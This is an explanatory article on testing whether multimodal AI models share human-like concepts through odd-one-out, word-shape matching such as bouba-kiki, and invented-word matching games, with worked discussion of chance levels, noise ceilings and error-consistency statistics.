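# Comparing humans and multimodal AI in guessing and matching games as a test for human-like concepts

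## What the studies ask and how the games work

Cognitive scientists and AI researchers often compare human concepts with those of AI systems by giving both the same guessing or matching game. Most of the systems are multimodal models, which take images as well as text. In a typical trial, the player sees three photographs, such as a suit, a flamingo and a car, and picks the one least like the other two. This example comes from *VICE* (Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues, 2022), in which people compare all three pairs and choose the most similar one. The remaining object is the odd one out.

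This question has no single correct answer. Somebody thinking of manufactured goods drops the flamingo, and somebody thinking of a garden party might drop the car. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior*, point out that the choice depends heavily on the other pictures shown. A tomato goes with milk if the third picture is a table, because tomatoes and milk are both food, but perhaps not if the third picture is wine. If the other pictures are a lipstick and a rock, the tomato could go with the lipstick (both are red) or with the rock (people can throw both).

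Suppose most people drop the rock, and a model does too. The model may sort objects much as people do, or it may just be good at detecting red. One trial cannot show which is true, and it is surprisingly hard to say how many trials, and what kind, would be enough.

### Concepts and shared conceptual structure

Philosophers disagree about what a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) lists three main options: a mental representation, an ability, or an abstract object such as the meaning of a word. A behavioural definition is enough for comparing people with machines. A concept is whatever lets a person or system treat different things as the same kind and apply the grouping to new cases. This is close to the ability view, on which having the concept CAT might mean being able to tell cats from non-cats and draw certain inferences about cats.

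The behavioural definition of a concept is broad. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, reserves the word "concept" for representations that can be used in deliberate thought and recombined freely, so that anyone who can think "Anji loves Bryce" can also think "Bryce loves Anji". The sharp difference English speakers hear between the sounds /r/ and /l/ counts as a concept under the behavioural definition but not under Shea's. *From Found to Designed* (2026) also uses a stricter standard, under which a concept supports generalisation and communication and stays stable across encounters and individuals. The concept-like features that researchers have found inside language models fall far short of that standard. A model can therefore pass every game in the literature and still lack concepts in the stricter sense.

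Shea also distinguishes a concept from the information stored with it. A person planning to hunt birds and a person planning to keep one as a pet may use the same concept, BIRD, but draw on quite different facts. A game elicits some of that stored information on one occasion, under one set of instructions.

Two systems have a shared conceptual structure when they draw similar distinctions and similarities among the same things, across tasks and new cases. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that judgments about whether two parties understand each other should be based on this shared structure, not on fluent use of language. They use a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "stage in the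 life of a rabbit", and all three fit everything the linguist can observe.

The practical worry about AI is that instructions fail when the words mean different things to the person and the system. Rane and colleagues cite an image classifier that learned to attach the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs. They also describe a young child who thinks a tall thin glass holds more juice than a short wide one when the amounts are equal. An adult and this child may both want to divide the juice fairly and still quarrel, because only the adult has the concept of volume. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and Ho, 2023) argues that an AI system therefore has to represent a situation as people do before it can reliably share their values about it. The match need not be perfect. Two people can buy apples together even if the word "apple"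 makes one think of a sweet red one and the other of a tart green one.

### The formats

In forced matching, the player gets one item and must choose its match from a fixed set of options. The item may be an invented word, and the options may be a rounded and a jagged shape, or several drawings. In another version, the player learns a new name for an object and decides which altered copies the name still applies to. The wrong options, which researchers call foils, strongly affect how much the task demands. Picking a cat from among three trucks requires a much less detailed concept of a cat than picking it from among three foxes.

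In odd-one-out games, like the one with the flamingo, the player compares pictures with each other and has no word to match. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, though, participants first saw worked examples explaining that they could base their odd-one-out choices on meaning or appearance.

A reference game has two players. The director knows which picture in a set is the target and describes it, and the matcher has to find it. Over repeated rounds, human partners tend to settle on a short description, which researchers call a convention. For example, "the one that looks like somebody kneeling with their arms out" may become "the kneeler".

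Clue games have no list of options. One player gives a word or draws a sketch, and the other has to name the hidden concept from everything they know.

In rule induction, the player sees a few examples of a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new case. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses puzzles made of coloured grids. In one, the solver has to notice that the answer is always the colour in the middle of a row. A solver can get a right answer from a rule the designer didn't intend, so Beger and colleagues distinguish performance (the observed score) from competence (the ability the test should reveal).

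Words are much easier to collect than pictures, but a model trained on text can put "tomato" with "milk" because the two words appear in similar sentences, even if it can't recognise either thing. Zheng and colleagues showed their photographs without labels or captions, so players had only the pictures to go on. Pictures also test whether a word connects to the thing it names, which is why Rane and colleagues regard the alignment of concepts as a multimodal problem. However, pictures bring in colour, texture and background, any of which can serve as a shortcut. For example, a model might identify a wolf by the snow behind it.

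### Four claims that are easy to confuse

A researcher who runs such a game might claim that the model scores as well as people, gives the same answers, makes the same mistakes, or organises things in the same way. A paper can have good evidence for one of these claims but none for another.

To say that a model scores as well as people, a study needs an answer key. The key may be the designer's rule, the intention of whoever made the item, or the choice of the human majority. The study also needs a human score, which can depend on how people are tested. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave people and 20 models the same 960 questions about images. Thirteen of the models outscored people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds, but only six outscored people who read the question first and then looked for as long as they liked.

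Equal scores also don't show whether people and models got the same questions right. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), human and model accuracy across 19 kinds of question had a rank correlation of −0.64, on a scale from −1 to 1, so models tended to do better on the kinds that people did worse on. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, while the models did worst on tasks like counting objects and reading text in images.

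A model can match people's answers overall but differ from them on individual items. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compares the properties that people and language models connect with abstract concepts. Even when a model used a type of property about as often as people did, it often attached it to different concepts. The models also resembled one another much more than they resembled people, so agreement among five models is not five independent pieces of evidence that an answer is human-like. In games without a right answer, such as odd-one-out, a model can only be scored against what people chose, so answering correctly means the same thing as giving the answers people give.

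"The same mistakes" is ambiguous. Two players may both fail to recognise a blurred cat, but one answers "dog" and the other "clock". Xu and Bikakis (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, introduced misclassification agreement to catch this: it measures how often two players choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, then found that the two kinds of likeness come apart. On mildly distorted photographs several models came close to the human level in which wrong answer they gave. In which photographs they missed, people remained more like each other than the models were like people. (With only two options the difference disappears, because there is just one way to be wrong.)

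The claim about organisation concerns the relations among many items at once. One way to test it is to have people and a model rate how different every pair of items is (190 pairs for twenty objects), then correlate the two sets of ratings, as in *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Another way is to compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for items, with similar items getting similar lists. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) offers a general framework for comparisons of this kind. Rane and colleagues caution that even a close match does not guarantee that a model uses human concepts in a human way.

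A model that matches humans on one task may not match them on another. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 vision models on four tasks that involve grouping colours, shapes or objects. Rankings of the models by human-likeness agreed only weakly between tasks, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.62. Shared conceptual structure has to hold across tasks, so a match on one game is only partial evidence for it.

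### Chance level and noise ceiling

The chance level is the score a player would expect from random guessing. It is 50% with two options and 33% with three photographs. The benchmarks that Kang and colleagues used offer between two and five options, so their chance levels range from 50% down to 20%. A score of 60% is only 10 percentage points above chance with two options, but three times chance with five. Kang and colleagues therefore reduced every question to two options before pooling them.

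Players can also score well by luck in short games. In 20 trials with two options each, someone flipping a coin will get 12 or more right about a quarter of the time. In a clue game without a list of possible answers, random guesses are almost never right, so even a few correct answers are informative. But someone then has to decide whether "kitten" counts as "cat".

The noise ceiling, at the other end of the scale, is the best score any predictor could reach given how much people's responses differ. Suppose 20 people each judge three odd-one-out trials, and the most popular object is picked by 18 of them on the first trial, 12 on the second and 9 on the third. A predictor does best by always naming the most popular object, which matches 90%, 60% and 45% of the individual answers, or 65% on average. The noise ceiling for these trials is therefore 65%.

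Zheng and colleagues estimated their ceiling this way from 614 trials, each judged by at least 20 people, and got 67.3%. Their statistical model, fitted to other people's choices, correctly predicted 63.7% of choices. Chance level was 33.3%, so the model covered about 89% of the distance from chance to the ceiling.

The ceiling depends on how a study scores the model. If a study scores a model against the majority choice instead of individual answers, a perfect score becomes possible again. Athreya and Malladi use a ceiling of 86.3%, from a test–retest comparison, for odd-one-out choices on photographs from the same object collection. One study's 64% can't be meaningfully compared with another's 80% without checking the ceilings.

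In studies of similarity ratings, researchers often give the ceiling as a range. For the upper bound, they compare each person with the average of the whole group, which raises the result slightly because that person is part of the average. For the lower bound, they compare each person with the average of everyone else. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) uses both bounds. If a model scores below the ceiling, a better model could still improve on it. Reaching the ceiling may be less impressive than it seems. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) notes that if the ceiling itself is low, the experiment may need to be more sensitive.

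### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to find out whether two players get the same items right and wrong more often than their accuracies alone would produce. For each item the measure records only whether each player was right. Observed agreement is the share of items on which both were right or both were wrong. Expected agreement is what two unrelated players with the same accuracies would show:

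expected agreement = (accuracy A × accuracy B) + (error rate A × error rate B)

Error consistency is then Cohen's kappa, an older statistic for agreement between raters:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If a person and a model are each right on 80% of items, their expected agreement by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they actually agree on 70% of items, kappa is 0.02 / 0.32, or about 0.06. A model can therefore agree with people 70% of the time and have almost nothing in common with them beyond being fairly good at the game.

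Each player makes 20 mistakes over 100 items, and only the number of mistakes that fall on the same items can vary.

| Errors on the same items (of 20 each) | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| 15 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1 |

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) show in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that if two players were equally accurate, and one copied a share of the other's results and produced the rest independently, kappa would equal the share copied. Here that share would be about 6%.

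Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to image classifiers of the time, using photographs that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Pairs of people had an average kappa of 0.331. The classifier ResNet-50 reached 0.068 with people, and CORnet-S, a network built to imitate the primate visual system, reached 0.066. The two networks scored 0.711 with each other. Newer models do better. In the tests by Kang and colleagues, the best match between a model and the human majority was about 0.4, compared with 0.63 between one person and the majority of the others. The tasks differ too much for these figures to measure a rate of progress, but the best model's agreement with people is no longer close to zero.

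A high kappa does not show that two players work in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues say shared errors are necessary for a shared strategy but not sufficient, and give the example of two sorting procedures that always produce the same output by different steps. Kappa also rises with every photograph that is too dark for anyone to make out.

Low kappa values also need careful interpretation, especially now that models often outscore people. Suppose a person is right on 80% of items and a model on 95%, and the person also missed every item the model got wrong. The model's errors are then as human-like as they could be on this measure, yet observed agreement is 0.85, expected agreement is 0.77, and kappa is only 0.35. Klein and colleagues prove that if the model makes no errors, kappa is zero however the person performs.

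In Athreya and Malladi's silhouette task, 34 of the 45 models were more accurate than the human observers, but only four of those 34 were as consistent with people as people were with each other. Athreya and Malladi argue that this gap is real because accuracy does not determine kappa. Given the arithmetic above, that seems too strong, and some of the shortfall in consistency may come from the models being better at the task. Their higher accuracy cannot explain all of it, since four of the more accurate models still reached the human level of consistency.

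Kappa estimates are also noisy. Klein and colleagues measure the noise by bootstrapping, which means they repeatedly draw trials at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and recompute kappa each time. In their simulations, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 trials, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in a well-known earlier comparison. Their reanalysis of that comparison, which covered 52 models, supported its main conclusion that people were more consistent with each other than models were with people. The ranking of the models was much less certain, and every model's interval overlapped with its neighbours'. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per player, at an accuracy of around 75% and never above 90%. Athreya and Malladi had 80 silhouettes per model, so their count of four could easily change with a new set of pictures.

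## Matching nonsense words to round and jagged shapes

In the best-known matching game of this kind, a player sees a rounded blob and a jagged star and decides which is "bouba" and which is "kiki". Most people call the blob "bouba" and the star "kiki", which psychologists call the bouba-kiki effect. Neither word has a definition that players could remember, but the experiment is now famous, so some players may already know the usual answer.

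### The effect in people

The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler described the effect in 1929 using the words "baluba" and "takete" (he later replaced "baluba" with "maluma"). Ramachandran and Hubbard popularised it in 2001 with "bouba" and "kiki", and reported that 95% of people named the jagged shape "kiki". That number comes from an easy version of the game. *What does Kiki look like?* (Verhoef, Shahrasbi and Kouwenhoven, 2024) notes that showing two shapes with one obvious difference beside two words with one obvious difference prompts players to match the differences.

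Ćwiek, Fuchs and colleagues (2022), in *The bouba/kiki effect is robust across cultures and writing systems*, ran a harder version online with 917 speakers of 25 languages, who saw both shapes but heard only one recorded word at a time. An estimated 72% matched both words as expected. Raw rates ranged from 36% among Romanian speakers to 100% among Swedish speakers, of whom there were only 21. "Bouba" was the stronger cue. On first trials, people reliably matched "bouba" to the round shape in 22 of the 25 languages, but reliably matched "kiki" to the jagged shape in only 11.

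People who show the effect may still rely on different features of the shapes. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *When "Bouba" equals "Kiki"*, added waves to the outline of a circle. Participants in both the United States and Taiwan were more likely to answer "kiki" when the waves were more numerous, deeper or spikier. The Americans gave more weight to depth and the Taiwanese to spikiness.

Researchers still disagree about what causes the bouba-kiki effect. One explanation is acoustic. The vocal cords vibrate throughout "bouba", and most of its energy is at low frequencies, while the sound of "kiki" stops and starts and has more energy at high frequencies. Another explanation is that the mouth movements used to say the words resemble the shapes. *Resolving the bouba-kiki effect enigma* (Fort and Schwartz, 2022) instead attributes the effect to the physical properties of round and spiky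 objects.

The shapes of the letters might also contribute to the effect, since *b*, *o* and *a* are rounder than *k* and *i*. Ćwiek and colleagues asked other people to match the written words to the shapes by appearance alone, in nine non-Roman scripts. How well the letters fitted the shapes did not reliably predict how speakers of languages written in those scripts had answered when they heard the words. Himba speakers in Namibia who cannot read also show the effect, so letter shapes can't be its only cause, though they may strengthen it.

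Most models in these experiments receive the words as text and cannot hear or pronounce them. They could still learn some associations between sound and shape from vocabulary. Ćwiek and colleagues cite a finding that English nouns for round things, such as "balloon" and "globe", are more likely to contain rounded vowels and sounds made with the lips, while nouns for spiky things, such as "spike" and "cactus", more often contain a hard *k*.

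### Scoring both shapes of a pair

Ćwiek and colleagues counted a participant as showing the effect only if they matched both words to the expected shapes. *Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, Shahrasbi and Verhoef, 2025) applies the same rule to AI models. Someone who flips a coin for each word gets both right 1/2 × 1/2 = 25% of the time.

This strict scoring is useful mainly because it catches players who simply prefer one answer. The players below are hypothetical, and each makes two independent choices.

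| Player | "Bouba" to round | "Kiki" to jagged | Average of the two | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Always picks the round shape | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Picks the round shape 80% of the time, whatever the word | 80% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Prefers the round shape but responds slightly to the word | 90% | 30% | 60% | 27% |
| Responds strongly to the word | 85% | 85% | 85% | 72% |

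A report that a model matched "bouba" to the round shape 90% of the time is therefore of little use without the figure for "kiki". As the fourth row shows, strict scoring can make a real but weak response to the word look like chance when the model strongly prefers one shape.

Ćwiek and colleagues compared their 72% with a baseline of 50% rather than 25%. A person who has just matched "bouba" with the round shape may match "kiki" with the remaining one by elimination, in which case only the first choice is free. For a model that receives each trial separately, 25% is the natural baseline.

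### Testing CLIP as researchers test people

Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested CLIP, a 2021 model from OpenAI. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings. Many later multimodal models reuse its image network. The team used two versions, one built on an older image-recognition design called ResNet and one on a vision transformer (ViT).

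They assembled 17 pairs of shapes, nine of them from earlier experiments with people. They made the other eight by scattering points at random inside a circle, then joining the points with straight lines for the jagged shape and smooth curves for the round one. The two shapes in each of these eight pairs differ only in their edges, so a model can't succeed by noticing that one is larger or darker.

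The labels came from four sources. The first was the classic set of "bouba", "kiki", "maluma" and "takete", and the second was a control list of ordinary English adjectives for round and sharp things. The other two were large sets of pseudowords (invented but pronounceable words) built from sounds that people tend to hear as round or sharp. One set used two-syllable words and the other used three-syllable words, such as "bodubo" and "kitaki".

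For each shape, the team put every label into ten different sentences, such as "The label for this image is bouba", and for each sentence took the label to which CLIP gave the highest probability. With the English adjectives, both versions got about 80% of pairs right, so they could tell the shapes apart and connect them to words, though Kouwenhoven and colleagues remark that 80% is rather low for such an obvious contrast. With the pseudowords, the scores were mostly at chance. A few combinations of sentence and word set did better, but not consistently. CLIP also tended to give the same few labels to many different pictures.

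The second test used Grad-CAM, which estimates how much each region of an image contributed to a model's output. The team placed a round and a jagged shape side by side in one image, supplied a label, and added up the contributions from each half, counting the half with the larger total as the model's choice. This resembles the task used by Ćwiek and colleagues and has the same 25% chance level. Neither version reliably beat chance on the classic words. The heat maps mostly highlighted the centres of the shapes or the empty background instead of the edges.

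The attention test is more informative for the ViT version than for the ResNet version. The ResNet version favoured round shapes even when the label was an English adjective, so it failed the control, and its failure on pseudowords shows little. The ViT version passed the control but performed at chance on the pseudowords.

### A strong effect in embeddings

Alper and Averbuch-Elor had reached the opposite conclusion in *Kiki or Bouba?* (2023). They built 648 three-syllable pseudowords, half from "sharp" letters (*p, t, k, s, h, x* with *e, i*) and half from "round" ones (*b, d, g, m, n, l* with *o, u*). The letter *a* could appear in either kind of word.

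They then looked for a direction in CLIP's embedding space that runs from round to sharp. They chose ten adjectives such as "spiky" and "jagged" and ten such as "round" and "plump", put each into the phrase "a 3D rendering of a ___ object", and computed the embeddings, scaled to length 1. Subtracting the sum of the round embeddings from the sum of the sharp ones gives a vector that points towards "sharp". The score of a pseudoword is the dot product

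score(w) = v(w) · d

where v(w) is the embedding of the pseudoword in a similar phrase and d is the sharp-minus-round vector, both scaled to length 1. A higher score means the word lies nearer the sharp end.

AUC summarises the scores as the probability that a randomly chosen "sharp" pseudoword scores higher than a randomly chosen "round" one, so 0.5 is chance. CLIP reached 0.77. Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, reached 0.74 when scored on the pictures it produced for each pseudoword. In the reverse test, which sorted the adjectives by their closeness to the two kinds of pseudoword, CLIP reached 0.98 and Stable Diffusion 0.97.

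They also checked Stable Diffusion's pictures without the adjectives. A corner-detecting program found an average of 12.75 corners in pictures generated from sharp pseudowords and 11.47 in those from round ones. The difference is small, but over 32,400 images it is very unlikely to be luck. When people saw two pictures and guessed which pseudoword had produced which, they were right 73% of the time for "kiki" and "bouba" but only 55% of the time for the other pseudowords, just above the chance level of 50%.

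### How the methods reach opposite verdicts

For the CLIP half of this result, Alper and Averbuch-Elor compared text embeddings only with other text embeddings, whereas Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave CLIP a shape and tested which word it matched to the shape. A model could place "kitaki" near "spiky" because of patterns in English vocabulary, yet not use that association when it processes a drawing of a star.

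A control test by Alper and Averbuch-Elor supports this reading. They ran the same test on four models trained only on text, and the two larger ones scored 0.76 and 0.74, about the same as CLIP, so a model evidently doesn't need training on images to reach that score. CLIP did much better than those two models on the reverse test (0.98 against 0.82 and 0.71), so training on images may still help.

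The two methods also set different standards. An AUC of 0.77 means that, given one pseudoword of each kind, the scores put them in the expected order 77% of the time. This resembles the easy version of the human game, in which the player is given both words, and an overall preference for one kind of word doesn't affect it. Strict pair scoring penalises such preferences heavily. CLIP might therefore have a weak association hidden by a bias, like the player in the fourth row of the table.

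Verhoef and colleagues had already looked for a hidden association of this kind by comparing CLIP's probabilities for every syllable across round and jagged shapes, instead of only its top choice. They found no significant effect. Oddly, the top choices alone showed a modest effect in the expected direction. CLIP may have a small association, but whether it appears depends on how researchers measure it, and it is far weaker than the one in people.

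The choice of model might explain the disagreement, but the choice of pseudowords doesn't, because Kouwenhoven and colleagues included words built the way Alper and Averbuch-Elor built theirs. Alper and Averbuch-Elor used OpenCLIP, an open-source counterpart of CLIP trained on about two billion captioned images. Nobody in this exchange has run both methods on the same version of the model, which would be the obvious way to settle it.

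A replication in Japanese led to a further objection to the embedding method. *Investigating Iconicity in Vision-and-Language Models* (Iida and Funakura, 2024) applied the method to Japanese versions of Stable Diffusion and CLIP and got AUCs of 0.51 and 0.43. The models placed *p* towards the round end and *g* towards the sharp end, the reverse of the English pattern. Japanese vocabulary has the same tendencies, as in *pocha-pocha* ("chubby") and *giza-giza* ("serrated"). Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that the method detects links between word form and meaning in a particular language rather than a general association between sounds and shapes.

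That criticism of the method seems right, but the Japanese result is weak evidence that the models differ from people. The answer key came from research on how English speakers hear these sounds, and Iida and Funakura did not test their pseudowords on Japanese speakers. To Japanese speakers, *p* might well sound round, as it does in the models' answers.

The measurement may also have failed. Iida and Funakura report a cosine similarity of 0.98 between the summed round adjectives and the summed sharp adjectives, an angle of only about 11 degrees. In the English study, the similarity was 0.93, or about 22 degrees. The difference between two such similar vectors may capture little about shape. Iida and Funakura also used ten round adjectives and eight sharp ones, so part of the difference between the sums reflects the number of words.

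### Famous words and fresh ones

"Bouba" and "kiki" appear in textbooks, news articles and many research papers. A model whose training text includes the sentence "people call the round shape bouba" can pass the test by recalling it, and so can a person who has heard of the effect. Of the 175 people in Alper and Averbuch-Elor's study, 88 had already heard of it, but the others did almost as well.

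The models in that study probably weren't recalling the bouba-kiki experiment from their training data. Alper and Averbuch-Elor searched the roughly two billion captions in the training dataset and found only 12 that referred to both "bouba" and "kiki". Stable Diffusion also produced nothing coherent when they asked it for a picture of the experiment. Large language models train on far more prose than captions, so these findings don't make recall unlikely for them.

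The famous pair, "kiki" and "bouba", is also a very small sample. When Alper and Averbuch-Elor reworded their prompt for CLIP, the AUC over all 648 pseudowords stayed between 0.75 and 0.84. But the gap between "kiki" and "bouba", in percentile ranks among the pseudowords, ranged from 67 points in the expected direction to 35 points in the opposite direction. A study that used only those two words could have found the expected effect or its reverse, depending on the prompt.

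Newly invented words deal with both problems, but a model could still match them using a memorised rule. Many articles about the effect explain that *k* and *t* sound sharp while *b* and *m* sound round, and a model could apply this to "kitaki" as easily as to "kiki". A harder test is to collect human ratings for hundreds of new words and see whether the model ranks them in the same order as people do.

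### Models that generate answers

CLIP scores labels but can't write a reply, so its results don't show how chatbots behave. Verhoef and colleagues asked GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, to choose the best of 36 syllables for each shape, and its choices followed the human pattern. When they let it combine two syllables into a word, it answered "nohmoh" in 25 of 33 trials, 12 times for jagged shapes and 13 times for round ones. In *Extending Cross-Modal Association Research*, Kras (2025) found only weak and inconsistent evidence of the effect in Molmo and Llama 3.2, two openly available models from late 2024.

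Kras also describes a more favourable result by Marklová and colleagues (2025), who had GPT-4 invent words for given meanings. People guessed the meanings more often than chance, and GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than people. However, the models may have had an advantage because a model had made up the words.

*Hearing Like Humans?* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used recordings to test eight models that accept speech, four of which also accept images. In the task closest to the human one, these four had to match a recording of "bouba" or "kiki" to one of two shapes. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash chose the expected shape every time, while people who spoke the same ten languages did so 81% of the time for "bouba" and 62% for "kiki".

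The three open models failed, mostly because of biases unrelated to sound. On every trial, Gemma 4 picked whichever shape came first. Because the team had balanced the order, it scored about 50%, as random guessing would. Qwen3-Omni picked the jagged shape about 80% of the time, whatever the word.

Tsai and colleagues then asked the models to rate 536 much less familiar pseudowords for roundness and pointedness. Gemini's ratings correlated with human ratings at only 0.39, against a noise ceiling of 0.84. The best model, Qwen3-Omni, reached 0.47. Human judgments of these words depend most on spectral tilt, the balance of energy between low and high frequencies, and the models' ratings barely varied with it.

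Tsai and colleagues suspect that Gemini passed the shape task by recognising two well-known words, but another of their results complicates this explanation. When they played the same recordings without any shapes, Gemini classified "kiki" as rounded every time with English instructions and as pointed every time with Japanese instructions. Perhaps Gemini needs the pair of shapes to recognise the famous experiment.

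Poor perception of shapes can't explain the low correlations. When the four models that accept images rated 90 shapes without any sound, their ratings correlated with people's at 0.94 to 0.97, close to the ceiling of 0.99. They distinguish round shapes from jagged ones much as people do, but most of them don't connect that distinction to the sounds of words in the same way.

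## Matching invented words to the drawings made for them

Bouba-kiki experiments use a single contrast, round against jagged, and count the usual human choice as correct. *Cross-Modal Associations in Creativity* (Illion, Wang and Gabora, 2026) describes a more open-ended task, in which people and AI models invented words and made pictures to go with them. Other people and models then tried to match each picture to its word, and the models found more of the intended pairs. Illion and colleagues conclude that AI may be better than people at recognising associations that people find meaningful.

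### Making the pairs and rematching them

Twenty people each invented three words and drew a picture for every word, using pens, pencils and markers. On a worksheet, Illion and colleagues asked them for words that did not exist in any language they spoke, and for images that matched each word's "vibe" instead of depicting it literally. They could not define the words or include text in the images. ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.0 completed the same worksheet until each had made 60 word-image pairs, as many as the people made in total.

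The team removed words that only joined two existing words, such as "textneck", and images of recognisable objects. They arranged the remaining pairs in fifteen sets of ten, with both human-made and AI-made images in each set.

The matchers were 25 psychology students, 15 runs of ChatGPT 5.3 and 15 runs of Gemini 3.0. Each completed three sets, matching ten words to ten images without reusing an image, and rated the fit of every match from 1 to 5.

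People matched about 20% of the words to the intended image, ChatGPT about 40% and Gemini about 50%. Random matching would give 10%. The paper reports these averages to one digit, so ChatGPT's true figure could be from 35% to 45%.

People did about equally well on word-drawing pairs made by people, ChatGPT and Gemini, while each model did best on its own pairs. Only Gemini beat people on the human-made pairs. ChatGPT did no better than people on those, so its overall lead came from the AI-made pairs.

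### Whose associations the answer key records

An answer in this game is correct if it matches the word to the drawing its creator made for it. Suppose somebody invents the word "velmic" and draws a spiral for it, but four out of five other people match "velmic" to a cloud of dots. Those four people would be scored as wrong and a model that chose the spiral as right, even though most people find the association with the dots more meaningful.

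Gemini's lead on human-made pairs may mean that it is good at recovering one person's private idea. Illion and colleagues similarly suggest that the models picked up associations too weak to influence people's pairings. They compare this to a dog noticing patterns in its owner's behaviour that the owner is unaware of. But it is hard to say that people in general find an association meaningful if it is too weak to affect their choices.

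Testing the paper's conclusion would require comparing each model's choices with the choices most people made, including the wrong ones. If most people put "velmic" with the dots and Gemini does too, that is evidence of a shared association, even though both score zero. The paper does not compare wrong answers, and it may have too little data to do so. Each of the 25 people completed three of the fifteen sets, so only about five people saw any one set.

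Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, scored language models against people's choices in a game without pictures. The player sees a real Italian word, such as *alcolismo* ("alcoholism"), and decides which of two invented words, "enfi" or "mavinchi", is closer to it in meaning. Sixty Italian speakers had already played 50 rounds. Five language models from 2024 and 2025 agreed with individual people's choices between 49% and 59% of the time, where chance is 50%. Only Minerva-7B, a model trained from the start with Italian as a main language, reliably beat chance, and only with one of its two prompts.

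People often disagreed on these items, and the disagreement Chen and colleagues report implies a noise ceiling of at most about 71%. A much simpler program called fastText, which estimates a word's meaning from overlapping fragments of its spelling, reached 66%. It had an advantage because the designers had used it to choose the items, but its score shows that people's choices followed a pattern that the language models mostly missed. In a second game, where the player matched an invented word to one of two real words, the best language model reached 60% and fastText 58%.

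These models are older than the ones Illion and colleagues used, and a text game can't show how well Gemini 3.0 matches drawings. Still, the models in the Italian game had little success at predicting what invented words suggest to people, and Illion and colleagues' conclusion is about that ability.

### Sorting by source

A separate problem with the mixed sets is that a player may be able to tell who made each word and each image without seeing any connection between the two. Marker drawings on paper look different from generated images, and a model's invented words may have a recognisable style too. Illion and colleagues did not test whether players used these cues, which could triple the score of someone who is otherwise guessing.

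Matching words to images at random gives one correct pair on average, whatever the size of the set. With ten words and ten images, each word has a 1 in 10 chance of getting its own image, so the average number of correct matches is 10 × 1/10 = 1. With four words and four images, it is 4 × 1/4 = 1.

Suppose that people made four of the ten pairs and two models made three each. A player who sorts the words and images by source, then guesses within each group, gets one pair right per group on average. That player averages 3 out of 10 without knowing which word suits which drawing, or 2 out of 10 if there are only two sources. The chance level for this player is therefore 30% or 20%, but the study tests every score against 10%.

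Imperfect sorting also helps. If two sources contribute five pairs each, and the player sorts every image correctly but only 80% of the words, the player averages 10 × 0.8 × 1/5 = 1.6 correct matches.

These lucky hits add to the pairs that the player can really match. A player who can match three pairs and guesses the other seven will average four correct, because randomly matching the leftovers gives one more correct pair on average. If the player can also sort the leftovers correctly into three groups and guesses within each, the average rises to six, provided that each group contains at least one pair. Subtracting the lucky hits from the reported averages gives a rough idea of how many pairs each kind of player matched by a real association.

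| Player | Average correct out of 10 | Real matches if the player does not sort | Real matches if the player separates human-made from AI-made | Real matches if the player separates all three sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 | 1 | 0 | Not possible (guessing alone gives 3) |
| ChatGPT 5.3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.0 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Telling hand-made items from generated ones could account for people's entire margin over chance. The models scored too high for this to be the full explanation, but it could account for half of Gemini's margin over 10% and two thirds of ChatGPT's.

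Psychologists who use matching tests already know about this kind of risk. In *Rigorous idiography*, Evans, Carlyle and Paz (2023) recommend such tests for psychotherapy research, for example to see whether a therapist can match anonymous self-descriptions to the clients who wrote them. They show that guessing produces four or more correct matches less than 5% of the time, however many items there are (about 2% for ten items). They also warn researchers to remove details that give away the match, such as names or a client's unusual words. Without that precaution, the 5% limit fails. A player who uses such details to sort ten pairs into groups of four, three and three, and then guesses within each group, gets four or more right about 36% of the time.

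Building each set from a single source would fix this, because players could no longer sort by source. A human-made set should also include only one pair from each person, since each contributor made three pairs and may have a recognisable style. The existing data could partly show whether players sort by source. If they do, their wrong answers should fall mostly on images from the same source as the word. Without sorting, only about 27% of wrong answers would do so in a set with four pairs from one source and three from each of two others.

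Illion and colleagues list the visible difference between hand-made and generated images as a limitation, but their concern is that people's drawings may convey an idea less well than a model's images because people have limited skill, time and attention. They suggest giving people more time or having them draw digitally. Digital drawing might also make it harder to tell which images people made, although the words could still reveal their source.

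### Models and their own output

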